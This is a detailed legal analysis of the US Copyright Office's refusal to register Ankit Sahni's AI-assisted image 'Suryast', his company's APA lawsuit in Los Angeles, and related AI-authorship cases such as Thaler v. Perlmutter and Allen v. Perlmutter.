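Sahni's own case was also weak here, because two of his arguments conflicted. He argued that "Suryast" was not a derivative work because it was not "substantially similar" to the photograph, but as evidence of his authorship he cited the sunset, clouds, building and composition, which all come from the photograph. The less the image resembles the photograph, the less of his work it contains. He would have done better to drop the claim of dissimilarity and argue only that the image was a single work made in stages.

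### How Sahni's descriptions of the app changed

The Board repeatedly used Sahni's earlier statements to reject his later ones. It also cited a March 2023 interview with him on a Canadian law school's blog. In that post, *A.I. Paintings*, Chaturvedi reported Sahni's view that RAGHAV "chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette" and was more than a tool. The interview appeared six months after Sahni's lawyer asked the Office to remove RAGHAV as an author, and ten days before the April refusal.

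| Date | Setting | Sahni's account of RAGHAV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 | US application | An author of "2-D artwork" |
| April 2022 | Description for the Office | A co-author with a "distinct, disparate and independent" contribution |
| September 2022 | Request for reconsideration | No longer an author; the form should name only Sahni |
| March 2023 | Interview | More than a tool; it chooses the strokes and colours |
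| July 2023 | Second request for reconsideration | An assistive tool, or filter, that applies his directions mechanically |

Sahni's account also differs in the Canadian court case over the same image. There, according to CIPPIC, he still maintains that RAGHAV is a co-author that made a distinct and independent interpretation of his inputs. In the interview, he had said that no line could be drawn between his contribution and the app's. The interview claim was useful in Canada, where the statute defines joint authorship by contributions that are not distinct from each other, but in the United States it matched the objection the Office had made in June 2022.

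Sahni was running legal test cases in several countries, so he had reasons to describe the same program differently in each. His descriptions differ more in their labels than in their facts. In all of them, he supplied two images and a number, and the app produced the picture. But he could hardly expect the Board to accept the word "mechanically" after he had told the Office that the app's contribution was independent of his own. IPWatchdog concluded that applicants should settle their legal strategy before they write to the Office, because a changing account of the process can harm them.

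The contradiction probably did not cost him the registration. The Board stated in a footnote that it would have reached the same result if it had accepted the filter description, because selecting the strength of a filter is not creative enough to earn protection. In another footnote it said that the interview was not the basis for its conclusion. (The sentence it attributed to Sahni is Chaturvedi's paraphrase, not a direct quotation.)

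The footnote about filters is incomplete, however, because it addresses the numerical setting but not the underlying photograph. Under the guidance, an artist who edits an image in Photoshop remains the author of the modified image, and nobody would expect a photographer to lose her claim to a sunset photo because she applied a plain filter. If RAGHAV were an ordinary filter, the trivial setting would show only that Sahni had added little to his photograph, not that the photograph's expression had stopped being his. Even on that view, the Board could refuse registration only by also ruling, as it did, that the photograph was a separate work.

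### Why a disclaimer did not help

The Office does register works that contain AI-generated material. In its December 2023 letter, the Board reported that the Office had granted about 100 such applications so far that year, and that the applicants had disclaimed the AI contributions in all of them. By January 2025 the Office reported "hundreds" of registered works, and in January 2026 the government's lawyers wrote of "thousands".

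These figures show that using AI does not disqualify an applicant, but they can't be compared directly. The 100 covers part of one year, while "hundreds" is a running total. The lawyers' "thousands" refers to works "created using AI", which may be a broader group, and the January 2025 report they cite for it gives the lower figure. None of the counts comes with the number of refusals, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, so 100 is roughly one in 5,000.

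Levi and colleagues thought that "Suryast" arguably involved more human authorship than the AI pictures the Office had refused before, whose makers relied mainly on text prompts. But RAGHAV's contribution ran through the whole image, so in their view Sahni could not simply disclaim it and keep the rest. The Office offered to register Jason Allen's own Photoshop edits if he disclaimed the AI-generated image beneath them, but Sahni had no later edits to claim.

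He had taken the original photograph, and it remained perceptible in the result, so IP & Media Law Updates found it unclear what the Office would ask him to disclaim. He might have excluded the AI-generated colours and brushwork and claimed only the composition he had photographed, but he instead argued to the Board that he was the author of the entire picture. The Board's ruling would have blocked the narrower claim anyway, because it rejected the photograph's surviving elements as a basis for registration.

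The Office's general rules on disclaimers leave some room to question that ruling. In the Allen brief, the government's lawyers list material that applicants should disclaim: work that is in the public domain, previously published, previously registered or owned by someone else. Sahni owns his photograph, and the Board's invitation to register it suggests that he had not already done so. If he had not published it either, it fits none of those categories. But the list only gives examples, and elsewhere in the brief the lawyers state more broadly that applicants for derivative works must disclaim any preexisting material, which includes an author's own unpublished photograph.

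IPWatchdog suggested that registering the photograph by itself could also give Sahni some protection against copying of "Suryast". If enough of the photograph remains in "Suryast", someone who copies "Suryast" without permission may also be copying the photograph, and Sahni could sue over that. His claim would cover the building, the clouds and the framing, but anyone could still use the colours and brushstrokes that RAGHAV added.

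## What does the lawsuit argue, and what can the court order?

Sahni's company argues that he is the author of "Suryast" because his photograph determined what the picture shows and how it is arranged, and because he then chose the style the app used to repaint it. The company sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so the judge will review the Copyright Office's December 2023 decision instead of holding a trial about who made the picture. If the company wins, the judge will most likely send the application back to the Office. The judge could conceivably order the Office to register the image, but that would be very unusual.

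### The company's arguments

In the complaint's central passage, quoted by PetaPixel, the company contends that Sahni controlled the work by taking the photograph, which established its "baseline creative elements": buildings, a sunset, a large area of sky and "the relative location of each of these features". It says he then chose the style of "The Starry Night", with its particular palette, broad brushstrokes and curved lines, and used RAGHAV to add those features while keeping the baseline elements.

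The point about location contradicts the Review Board, which found that RAGHAV controlled where the sunset, clouds and building went. The company's account is closer to how style transfer works. It is also specific enough for the judge to check against the documents, unlike a general claim of "creative control."

Đuđić Kalinin's *Photographer Sues Copyright Office After His AI-Blended Van Gogh Photo Gets Rejected* quotes two more passages from the complaint. One lists as Sahni's creative choices the same five features he listed for the Board in 2023, from the sunset to the Van Gogh style. In the other, the company denies that "Suryast" is a derivative work, arguing that a "substantial transformation" of an earlier work is not one. Both passages follow Sahni's second request for reconsideration so closely that the complaint may be quoting it.

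This denial has some support in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind the judge in Los Angeles. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright suing over the film *E.T.* argued that any work based on an earlier one is derivative. The court disagreed and required substantial similarity. But the denial still conflicts, as it did before the Board, with the company's reliance on what RAGHAV kept from the photograph. Federal rules let a plaintiff plead inconsistent arguments, so the conflict doesn't make the complaint defective, but the company will eventually have to choose between the two.

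According to IP & Media Law Updates, the company also accuses the Office of applying a blanket rule without considering the facts of Sahni's case. This looks like its weakest argument, because the Board's letter discusses each of Sahni's three inputs and compares his successive descriptions of the app, and the Office was already registering other works that contained AI material. The company has a better chance if it focuses on specific arguments the Board did not answer.

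The Copyright Alliance summarises the claim differently, writing that Sahni used his photograph "to prompt the AI tool". The word "prompt" could matter because the Office treats prompts as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas. In the passage PetaPixel quotes, the company instead describes RAGHAV as modifying the photograph.

### Why a company, and why Los Angeles?

Sahni named himself as the only copyright claimant in his application, but the plaintiff is his company. A copyright owner can transfer the copyright in a signed document. The complaint refers to Sahni as "the Author", which is consistent with a transfer from him to the company, but the published accounts of the case do not describe one. The government may ask for proof of a transfer, since the company must show that the refusal harmed it and not just Sahni.

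The choice of plaintiff may also explain the choice of court. Someone who sues a federal official can generally file where the official resides, where the events took place or, if the case does not involve land, where the plaintiff resides. Sahni lives in New Delhi, so if he had sued on his own, he would probably have had to file in Washington, D.C. A company can file in the Los Angeles area if its main office is there.

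The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* would have bound a judge in Washington. A judge in Los Angeles may follow *Thaler* but does not have to. This advantage is modest because the company says a human made "Suryast", so it does not need to challenge the human authorship requirement.

### The case since May 2026

The published coverage deals only with the filing. *Copyright Office Sued Over Rejection Of AI 'Starry Night' Art* (Moreno, 2026) reported the suit three days after it began, and the other accounts followed within weeks. None of them names the judge or the company's lawyers, lists the counts or sets out the orders the company wants. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report of an answer, a motion, a schedule or a ruling.

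Under the ordinary deadlines, a plaintiff has 90 days to serve the complaint, and the government then has 60 days to respond. Even if the company served it on the last day, a response would have been due around 5 October 2026, unless the judge allowed more time.

The government would normally file the administrative record next, and both sides would then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Ninth Circuit approved this procedure in *Occidental Engineering Co. v. INS* (1985). It explained that the judge in such a case decides whether the evidence in the record permitted the agency's decision, and does not find facts. Sahni will therefore probably never testify.

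President Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter as Register in May 2025, but the Supreme Court left her in office on 30 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). She was still in office on 1 September while her appeal continued (Robertson, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*, 2026). If she loses that appeal, her successor will automatically replace her as the defendant, because the company sued her in her official capacity.

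### A final decision and a deadline

Courts review only final agency action under the APA. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The Review Board's letter of 11 December 2023 meets this test. Sahni had no further appeal inside the Office, whose regulations describe the Board's decision on a second request as final agency action. Section 701(e) of the Copyright Act also makes the Register's actions subject to the APA, with one exception that doesn't apply here.

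The refusals of June 2022 and April 2023 were only intermediate decisions, so the company is unlikely to gain much by objecting that the Office changed its main reason between them.

The deadline comes from 28 U.S.C. § 2401(a), which bars civil actions against the United States filed more than six years after the right to sue arose. The Ninth Circuit applied that limit to APA cases in *Wind River Mining Corp. v. United States* (1991). The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the six years start when final agency action injures the plaintiff. Sahni therefore had until December 2029, six years after the Board's letter. His company would have met even the three-year limit for copyright claims, which would have expired in December 2026.

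### What the judge can read

The judge can normally consider only the administrative record, meaning the documents the U.S. Copyright Office had when it made its decision. In its January 2026 brief in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Colorado case over Jason Allen's AI picture, the Office quotes the D.C. Circuit's view that a reviewing court should have "neither more nor less information" than the agency had. The Ninth Circuit follows the same basic rule.

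The record for "Suryast" should contain the application, the two original pictures and the output, Sahni's 17-page description, both requests for reconsideration and the Office's replies. It should also contain the research paper and the interview that the Board cited. Sahni, Raghav Gupta and Phillip Williams swore affidavits for the Canadian case that give the fullest account of how RAGHAV works, but these are outside the record because they were all made after the Board's decision.

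This probably harms the company less than it might seem. Gupta's explanation that the app preserves a photograph's content would help the company, but he also concedes that users may be unable to control the result, which would weaken its case. The published paper already describes how the method preserves content. Sahni had also told the Board that he took the photograph as part of making the final image, so his company does not need the affidavit in which he repeated this under oath.

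The Ninth Circuit listed a few exceptions in *Lands Council v. Powell* (2005). A judge may admit outside material to determine whether the agency considered all the relevant factors, or to explain technical terms or a complex subject. A judge may also admit documents that the agency relied on but left out of the record, or outside material in cases of bad faith. The company could use the technical exception to offer an expert's explanation of a feature map or a style setting, but not to retry the facts with a better witness.

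IP & Media Law Updates finds support for Sahni in the passage on perceptible human expression in the Office's January 2025 report on AI. The company cannot fault the Board for ignoring a report that came out thirteen months after the Board's decision. It can still cite the report as the Office's reading of copyright law, because the limit on the record applies to evidence, not legal argument.

New arguments are harder to introduce, because the Ninth Circuit generally treats an objection as waived if the plaintiff never raised it with the agency. Sahni asked the Board to recognise him as the author of the whole picture. If his company now offered to disclaim the colours and brushwork and claim only the composition, the government could reply that he never made that offer to the Office.

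### When is a refusal arbitrary?

A court can set aside the Copyright Office's refusal to register a work if the refusal is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under the last ground, if the Board misread the Copyright Act, the judge can set aside its decision even if the Board reasoned carefully. IP & Media Law Updates is therefore only partly correct when it describes the question in the *Suryast* case as whether the Office acted arbitrarily, not whether it reached the right answer.

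In the *Allen* brief, the government's lawyers list four grounds for calling an agency's decision arbitrary, taken from the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Colorado. A decision is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is wholly implausible, did not base the decision on the relevant factors, or made a clear error of judgment. The Ninth Circuit's similar list in *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008) includes reliance on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider.

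Sahni's strongest complaint under this test is that the Board never really answered his comparison with a painter's sketch. The point seems important, since the Board treated the photograph as a separate work and therefore disregarded everything in it.

The finding on placement is also vulnerable because it fits badly with the Board's own account of how RAGHAV works. But a judge might still find enough support for it in Sahni's early statements that the app's contribution was independent of his, since an agency can reasonably rely on an applicant's description.

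Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend the refusal with new reasons in court. The Office might have a good explanation of why a photographer's earlier picture differs from a painter's sketch, for example that a photograph is usually a finished work in itself. If the Board's letter does not include that explanation, the judge cannot rely on it to uphold the refusal.

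The APA also requires courts to disregard errors that made no difference. The government could cite the Board's statement that it would have refused registration even if RAGHAV were only a filter. But that alternative reason also depends on excluding the photograph's content, so it fails if the exclusion was wrong. An error about placement alone would matter less, because the Board excluded the whole photograph, including its layout.

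### Who decides questions of law?

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently.

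*Loper Bright* may change less in copyright than in other fields, because the Ninth Circuit did not give the Copyright Office's informal opinions full *Chevron* deference even before that ruling. In *Inhale, Inc. v. Starbuzz Tobacco, Inc.* (2014), a dispute over the shape of a hookah water container, the court followed the Office's view only to the extent that it had the "power to persuade".

Under the Supreme Court's ruling, courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact. The government's *Allen* brief argues that a court may set these aside only if they lack "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Where the evidence fairly supports two views, the agency's choice stands even if the judge would have chosen the other. Who wins an issue can therefore depend on whether the court treats it as a question of fact.

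| Issue | Type | Weight of the Board's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a separately fixed photograph be a stage in making a later picture? | Law | Only its power to persuade |
| If the photograph is a separate work, must the Office ignore its content when the same person claims the later picture? | Law | Only its power to persuade |
| Did Sahni take the photograph in order to make "Suryast"? | Fact | The Board made no clear finding |
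| Did the building's position come from the photograph or from RAGHAV? | Fact | Stands if the evidence reasonably supports it |
| Was choosing "The Starry Night" and a strength value creative enough? | Law applied to fact | Disputed |
| Did Sahni control enough of the picture to be its author? | Law applied to fact | Disputed |

The company should therefore present its case as a dispute about the meaning of the Act. The judge would independently review a claim that the Board misread the definition of "created", but would be more likely to defer to the Board on whether it gave too little credit to the photograph. The government has the opposite interest, and will probably describe the dispute as a routine application of familiar rules to one picture.

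### The government's case for deference

The government's lawyers describe *Allen* that way, and argue that applying "a settled legal standard" to the facts in a record does not involve *Loper Bright*, so the ordinary deferential test still applies. They add that a court must presume the agency's action valid until the challenger proves otherwise, and that deference is greatest on technical matters within the agency's expertise. They relied on Tenth Circuit precedents in the Colorado case, which do not bind the court in Los Angeles, but the government could find similar Ninth Circuit cases.

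They also cite copyright decisions. In *Esquire, Inc. v. Ringer* (1978), about the design of a street light, the D.C. Circuit referred to the Register's discretion over what to accept. In *Norris Industries v. ITT* (1983), about wheel covers, the Eleventh Circuit deferred to the Register on both how to interpret the law and how to apply it to the facts. Another court observed that the Register makes such decisions daily and has gained considerable expertise from them. The Office has at least been consistent. Its lawyers trace its authorship test from the Register's 1965 report through three editions of its practice manual, the most recent from 2021.

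Supreme Court decisions have weakened parts of this argument. Courts can no longer use *Norris* to justify deferring to the Register's interpretation of the law, because *Loper Bright* forbids it. The lawyers also rely on *Varsity Brands v. Star Athletica* (2015), in which the Sixth Circuit criticised a trial judge for not deferring enough to the Office's decisions to register cheerleading uniform designs. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2017, but it interpreted the statute independently, without relying on deference.

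The standard for AI-assisted work also probably isn't settled. Everyone in these cases accepts that an author must be human, but *Thaler* expressly left open how much of a picture a person must control when a machine renders it. A judge who has to work out that rule before applying it is deciding a question of law, and nothing in *Loper Bright* suggests leaving that question to the agency just because the case also involves facts.

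The Supreme Court explained how to review such mixed questions in *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankruptcy case from the Ninth Circuit. An appeals court should review a question afresh if answering it mainly requires developing legal principles for later cases, but defer to the lower court if it mainly requires weighing particular facts. The case is only an analogy here because it did not involve review of an agency. Still, it suggests that a court should decide for itself what counts as authorship with an AI tool, but defer to the Copyright Office on whether one strength setting showed creativity.

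The court also has little reason to defer to the Office on technical matters in this case. The Office has long experience judging whether a design is creative, but whether a neural network preserves a photograph's layout is a question about software. The Board based its answer on Sahni's description and a research paper, which a judge can also read.

### What could the judge order?

| Result | What the judge would have to conclude | What happens to the application |
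| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal upheld | The Board read the Act correctly and reasoned adequately | It stays refused unless the company wins an appeal |
| Sent back for new reasons | The Board missed an important argument or its explanation does not fit the evidence | The Office decides again and may refuse again |
| Sent back with a legal ruling | The Board misread the Act | The Office decides again, using the judge's reading |
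| Registration ordered | The Act and the record leave only one lawful answer | The Office must issue a certificate |

If the judge upholds the refusal, Sahni keeps whatever copyright he has and could apply to the Copyright Office again. The Board told Allen that he could file a new application if he disclaimed the AI-generated material, and Sahni could also try a narrower claim to the composition he photographed. A new registration would take effect later, so it would be less useful against earlier copying.

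If the court sends the case back for the Office to give new reasons, "Suryast" could remain unregistered for years, because the Office could refuse the image again with a fuller explanation of why the photograph is a separate work. Atari had a similar experience when it sued over the Register's refusal to register its video game *Breakout*. The D.C. Circuit returned the application to the Register in 1989, the Register refused it again, and the court returned it a second time in 1992. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that even a limited victory for Sahni or Allen could help other artists substantially, because it would require the Office to assess each person's creative control more closely.

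A legal ruling would help Sahni more. If the judge held that a photograph taken for a later picture can be part of the same work, the Board could no longer disregard the building, the sky and their arrangement just because the photograph had recorded them first. The Office would still have to decide whether Sahni had made one continuous work, and it might require him to disclaim the colours and brushstrokes. The ruling would not bind other trial courts, but applicants elsewhere would cite it.

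The government could appeal such a ruling to the Ninth Circuit immediately. If the company objected to the terms on which the judge sent the case back, it might have to wait to appeal, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Department of Commerce* (2004) that such an order is usually not final for private parties.

### Could the judge order registration?

The government's lawyers told the Colorado court that an order to register is outside the APA's scope. Allen had asked for such an order in his complaint, though apparently not in his later motion for summary judgment. The lawyers argued that even if the Office had abused its discretion, the remedy would be "renewed consideration", the D.C. Circuit's phrase in the Atari case. They also cited *Coach, Inc. v. Peters* (2005), in which a New York judge knew of no authority for ordering registration in an APA case.

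Their one Ninth Circuit authority, *Nova Stylings v. Ladd* (1983), is the most important for Sahni's company. The Ninth Circuit agreed with a trial judge that the court had no jurisdiction to compel registration under the mandamus statute, which lets courts order federal officials to perform a clear duty. It called APA review an adequate remedy. The decision rules out mandamus but does not settle what a judge can order after a successful APA case. *Coach* is also weaker than it looks, because the Office won that case, so the judge did not need to choose a remedy.

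The company could rely on two statutes. Under the APA, a court shall "compel agency action unlawfully withheld", a power the Supreme Court has limited to specific acts that the law requires an agency to take. Under section 410(a) of the Copyright Act, the Register "shall register" a claim once she determines that the material is copyrightable and the formalities are in order. If a judge concluded that "Suryast" met every condition, the Register would have no discretion left.

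The government's brief is slightly awkward on this point. Its lawyers first say that the Act prohibits the Office from registering uncopyrightable material, which suggests that the Office has a duty to decide correctly whether material is copyrightable. Near the end, in discussing remedies, they call the refusal a "discretionary act". These statements are consistent if the Register has discretion in judging the material but not in whether to register it after that. On that reading, however, she has no discretion left once only one judgment is lawful.

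Even so, the company would have to overcome courts' strong tendency to send cases back to the agency. In *INS v. Ventura* (2002), the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit for deciding an asylum question itself instead of returning it to the immigration authorities. The Court held that, except in rare circumstances, courts should let an agency first decide matters that the law places primarily in its hands. Section 410(a) assigns the determination to the Register. In the street-light case, a trial judge ordered the Register to register the design, but the D.C. Circuit overturned the order because it found her refusal reasonable.

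"Suryast" is a poor candidate for the exception. The Board never considered how much of the picture Sahni could claim if the photograph counted, or what he should then disclaim. A judge who ordered an unrestricted registration would decide both questions before the Office had, and the company's certificate might cover brushstrokes that Sahni has repeatedly attributed to the app.

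## What have courts decided about AI and authorship?

American courts have ruled that a machine cannot be an author, but none appears to have decided when a person who directs an AI program is the author of its output. The first answer may come from Colorado, where Jason Allen is suing the Copyright Office over a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. The judge in Los Angeles would not have to follow that ruling but does have to follow the Ninth Circuit, which has dealt with non-human creators twice, in cases about spirits and a monkey.

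### The spirits' book

In the Ninth Circuit case *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), both sides believed that celestial beings had composed the text in dispute. According to the book's followers, the beings delivered their teachings through a patient of a Chicago psychiatrist, Dr Sadler. Sadler and a few others, who called themselves the Contact Commission, asked the beings questions and arranged the answers into the Urantia Papers. The Urantia Foundation published the papers as a book in 1955. In 1990 a devoted reader, Kristen Maaherra, began giving away the full text on computer disks. She admitted copying it but argued that a book without human creativity is not a "work of authorship".

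The judges agreed with her that copyright law does not exist to protect the creations of divine beings, and that "some element of human creativity" was necessary. They found that element in the questions, which members of the Commission had chosen and worded. The questions had shaped the structure of each Paper and the order of the whole set. This selection and arrangement met the very low standard of creativity in *Feist*, so the Foundation had a valid copyright.

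That copyright covered only the arrangement of the revelations. The judges compared a single revelation to a fact, which anyone may repeat. Maaherra, however, had copied the entire book, including the arrangement. The judges contrasted her with the winning defendant in a 1941 California case, who had used another author's spirit-given "facts" to write a different text.

The decision supports the claims of people who write prompts more than it first appears to. In a later dispute over the same book, the Tenth Circuit (2003) recounted that the Commission typed the papers and corrected spelling and capitals but did not rearrange them. If so, people contributed almost nothing but questions. Someone who questions a chatbot for months and turns the answers into a book could make a similar claim to the book's structure, though not to its sentences.

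The case also offers Sahni's company some support. The judges looked at what the humans had done, regardless of whom they credited. They also excused the Foundation's renewal certificate for describing the book as a "work made for hire", which it probably was not. Sahni used the same label for RAGHAV's share on his first form. But the Foundation already had a registration, and nobody disputed how the Papers came about. In Sahni's case, the Review Board treated his labels as evidence of what the app did.

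The Ninth Circuit left open whether a computer can be an author. It observed that the statute does not expressly require "human" authorship and that computer-generated works were controversial. It required only that the creator be a "worldly entity", which, read literally, includes a computer. The case concerned a collection of texts, so the judges did not have to decide who is the author of a single picture.

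### The monkey's photographs

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered a case about a crested macaque in Sulawesi, Indonesia, that allegedly photographed himself in 2011 with a camera that wildlife photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published the pictures in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners. The animal rights group PETA then sued Slater and his company on the monkey's behalf for copyright infringement.

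An earlier Ninth Circuit decision about whales and dolphins bound the judges to accept that an animal can have constitutional standing, which requires a real injury that a court can remedy. They made clear that they thought that decision was wrong. But a plaintiff also needs a right to sue under the particular statute, and under the same decision an animal has that right only if Congress plainly provided it. The Copyright Act does not mention suits by animals, so Naruto lost. The judges found further support in the Act's references to an author's children, widow or widower, since animals do not marry or have legal heirs.

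Those remarks suggest that an author must be human, but the holding is about who may sue. At that stage of a case, judges assume the complaint's factual allegations are true, and PETA's complaint alleged that Naruto was the author and owner of the photographs. The Ninth Circuit therefore never decided whether Naruto or Slater was the author and owner, or whether anyone owned the photographs.

In its Colorado brief, the U.S. Copyright Office loosely summarizes Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra and Naruto v. Slater as refusals to extend copyright to non-human authors. The Foundation won its argument that the Urantia Book was copyrightable, and the monkey in Naruto lost because he had no right to sue. Neither ruling prevents a person from claiming copyright in a picture they made with a machine.

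### Thaler: a picture with no human author

The leading American decision on AI is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture of railway tracks running into an archway overgrown with plants. He applied to register the picture in May 2019, naming the machine as its only author and himself as its owner. He described the picture as "created autonomously by machine".

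After the Office refused to register the picture, Thaler confirmed in both his requests for reconsideration that it lacked "traditional human authorship", and argued that the human authorship requirement was itself unlawful. He also argued that because the law treats a company as the author of what its employees create, it should treat him as the author of what his machine created. He added only in court that he had instructed and directed the AI. The trial judge ruled that he had waived this argument by not making it to the Office. Thaler challenged that ruling in one sentence of his appeal brief, and the appeals judges found that insufficient.

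On 18 March 2025, three judges decided the one remaining question, holding that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act.

The Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, who wrote the opinion, examined how its other provisions treat authors:

- An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property.
- Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
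- A surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can inherit some of the author's rights.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- The Act refers to authors' nationality and domicile.
- The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions.
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people use.

Millett argued that these provisions, read together, make sense only if authors are human. She did not make any one of them a test for individual authors. A writer without children is still an author, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books even though the law barred them from owning the copyrights.

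She also relied on history. The Register of Copyrights had raised the question of computer authorship in the 1965 annual report, and the Office's 1973 practice manual required works to have a human origin. A commission on new technology that Congress set up in 1974 concluded in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, is an "inert instrument". The judges inferred that "author" already had a settled meaning when Congress passed the Act in 1976. This argument is less convincing than the one from the text, which is strong enough on its own. The commission reported two years after the Act, and the judges' main evidence for the earlier period was that nobody at its meetings had suggested that computers were authors.

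The judges rejected Thaler's comparison with companies because the Act says an employer is "considered" the author of an employee's work, which implies that a human author created it first and the law then gave the employer that status. Thaler also warned that the human authorship requirement would discourage people from building and using creative AI. The judges answered that machines do not respond to incentives, that people can still claim works they make with AI's help, and that Congress can change the law if needed. They did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

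Sahni first told the Office that RAGHAV was his co-author on "Suryast". Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about joint works, a program can't be a co-author because it does not intend anything. This does little harm to his company's case, since his lawyer asked the Office in 2022 to remove RAGHAV as a co-author.

### What Thaler left open

The D.C. Circuit said explicitly that people may own copyright in work they make with AI, as long as the author is a human, such as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) called the opinion a landmark and a setback for efforts to protect AI-generated creations, but that is right only for creations that no human claims to have made.

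The judges knew that other cases would be harder. They noted that the Copyright Office had refused some applications that did name a human author, and that the Motion Picture Association feared the Office's broad definition of generative AI would cover tools that film-makers already use. They called these disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed only a machine as the author.

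They contrasted his case with *Rearden v. Walt Disney*, a 2018 California trial court decision about motion-capture software. They read the decision as allowing companies to copyright work made with the software. The comparison is encouraging for Sahni, because motion capture starts from a human performance much as RAGHAV starts from a photograph. But *Rearden* doesn't provide a test, because the dispute was over whether the software's owner also owned its output, and the Copyright Office was not involved.

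Thaler asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The D.C. Circuit refused on 12 May 2025, after none of its judges asked for a vote. He then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing again in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the picture was a work made for hire. Alternatively, he claimed it under accession, the property rule by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

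By refusing the case, the Supreme Court left the lower court's decision in force where it already applied, in the federal courts in Washington, D.C. It did not rule on any of Thaler's arguments or set a precedent. The Court chooses most of its cases, and it takes one only if at least four of the nine justices vote to do so. They may refuse a case because the appeals courts do not disagree or because its facts are unusual, and they rarely give a reason.

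Even a full Supreme Court opinion in Thaler's case might not have helped with "Suryast". Thaler had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that no human made his picture, so the justices would have had no evidence of human direction to assess and no reason to decide how much of it copyright requires.

### Allen: more than 600 prompts

Allen makes the same argument that Thaler waived. His picture, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he told the examiner that he had entered text prompts in Midjourney "at least 624 times". Midjourney generated a grid of four images for each prompt. He picked one, generated four variations of it and chose the one he found acceptable. He then enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust details, and enlarged it again with another AI program, Gigapixel AI.

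Allen applied on 21 September 2022 as sole author and did not mention AI, but the Office already knew from press coverage of the prize that he had used Midjourney. The examiner asked for his prompts. Allen described what they covered, including the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and period, but refused to reveal the wording, comparing that to explaining a magic trick. The examiner accepted that the Photoshop edits added new authorship and offered to register them if Allen disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, lost both requests for reconsideration, and sued on 26 September 2024.

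Allen's first lawyer asked to withdraw in April 2025 because Allen had not paid all his bills, but Judge William J. Martínez refused, according to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Law360's timeline of the case. Within a week, Allen had hired the lawyer who represents Thaler. The two clients' cases depend on opposite facts, since Thaler told the Copyright Office that nobody had made his picture and Allen insists that he made his own.

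In August 2025 Allen asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial. He compared Midjourney to a camera and argued that a machine's involvement does not change the standard for authorship and that an author need not physically make the work. He relied on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 Supreme Court case that upheld copyright in a portrait photograph. He added that photographers often benefit from luck and that courts do not look for randomness as a reason to deny them protection. He also argued that an artist may select and adopt an accidental result. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him in September, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

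### The government's answer on prompts and control

The government's lawyers responded on 16 January 2026 and asked the judge to rule for the Office instead. Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The lawyers argue that Allen's prompts were ideas and that Midjourney translated them into expression.

The lawyers cite cases in which one person instructed another. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not its author, because she wrote none of the code. In 1990, the Eleventh Circuit held that a home builder was not an author of a floor plan, though he had given the designer a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished drawings. But in 1991 the Third Circuit held that a man who assembled maps and directed the printers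 in detail could be the author of the composite map, since the printers only carried out his design. The lawyers argue that the person giving instructions is the author only if the other's work is "rote or mechanical transcription", and Midjourney did far more than transcribe.

*S.O.S.* binds the judge in Los Angeles, so the government can use it against any claim based on Sahni's choice of style. It is less useful against a claim based on his photograph, which was a finished picture rather than a description of one.

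The lawyers also dismiss the number of prompts. They argue that effort does not create authorship and that nothing in the record shows the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. In their view, Allen could only accept each image or try again. This is not quite consistent with their own account of the variations feature, which produced new images resembling the one he had picked. His choice influenced those images, although he did not specify what would change.

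The Copyright Office's lawyers quote *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), in which the Tenth Circuit wrote that a court judging originality should look "only at the final product, not the process". This precedent fits their case poorly. Their case depends on the process, because nobody can tell from the final picture whether Allen or Midjourney determined a figure's dress or the direction of the light. The lawyers can answer that they never disputed the picture's originality, only who its author was, but then *Meshwerks* does not help them much.

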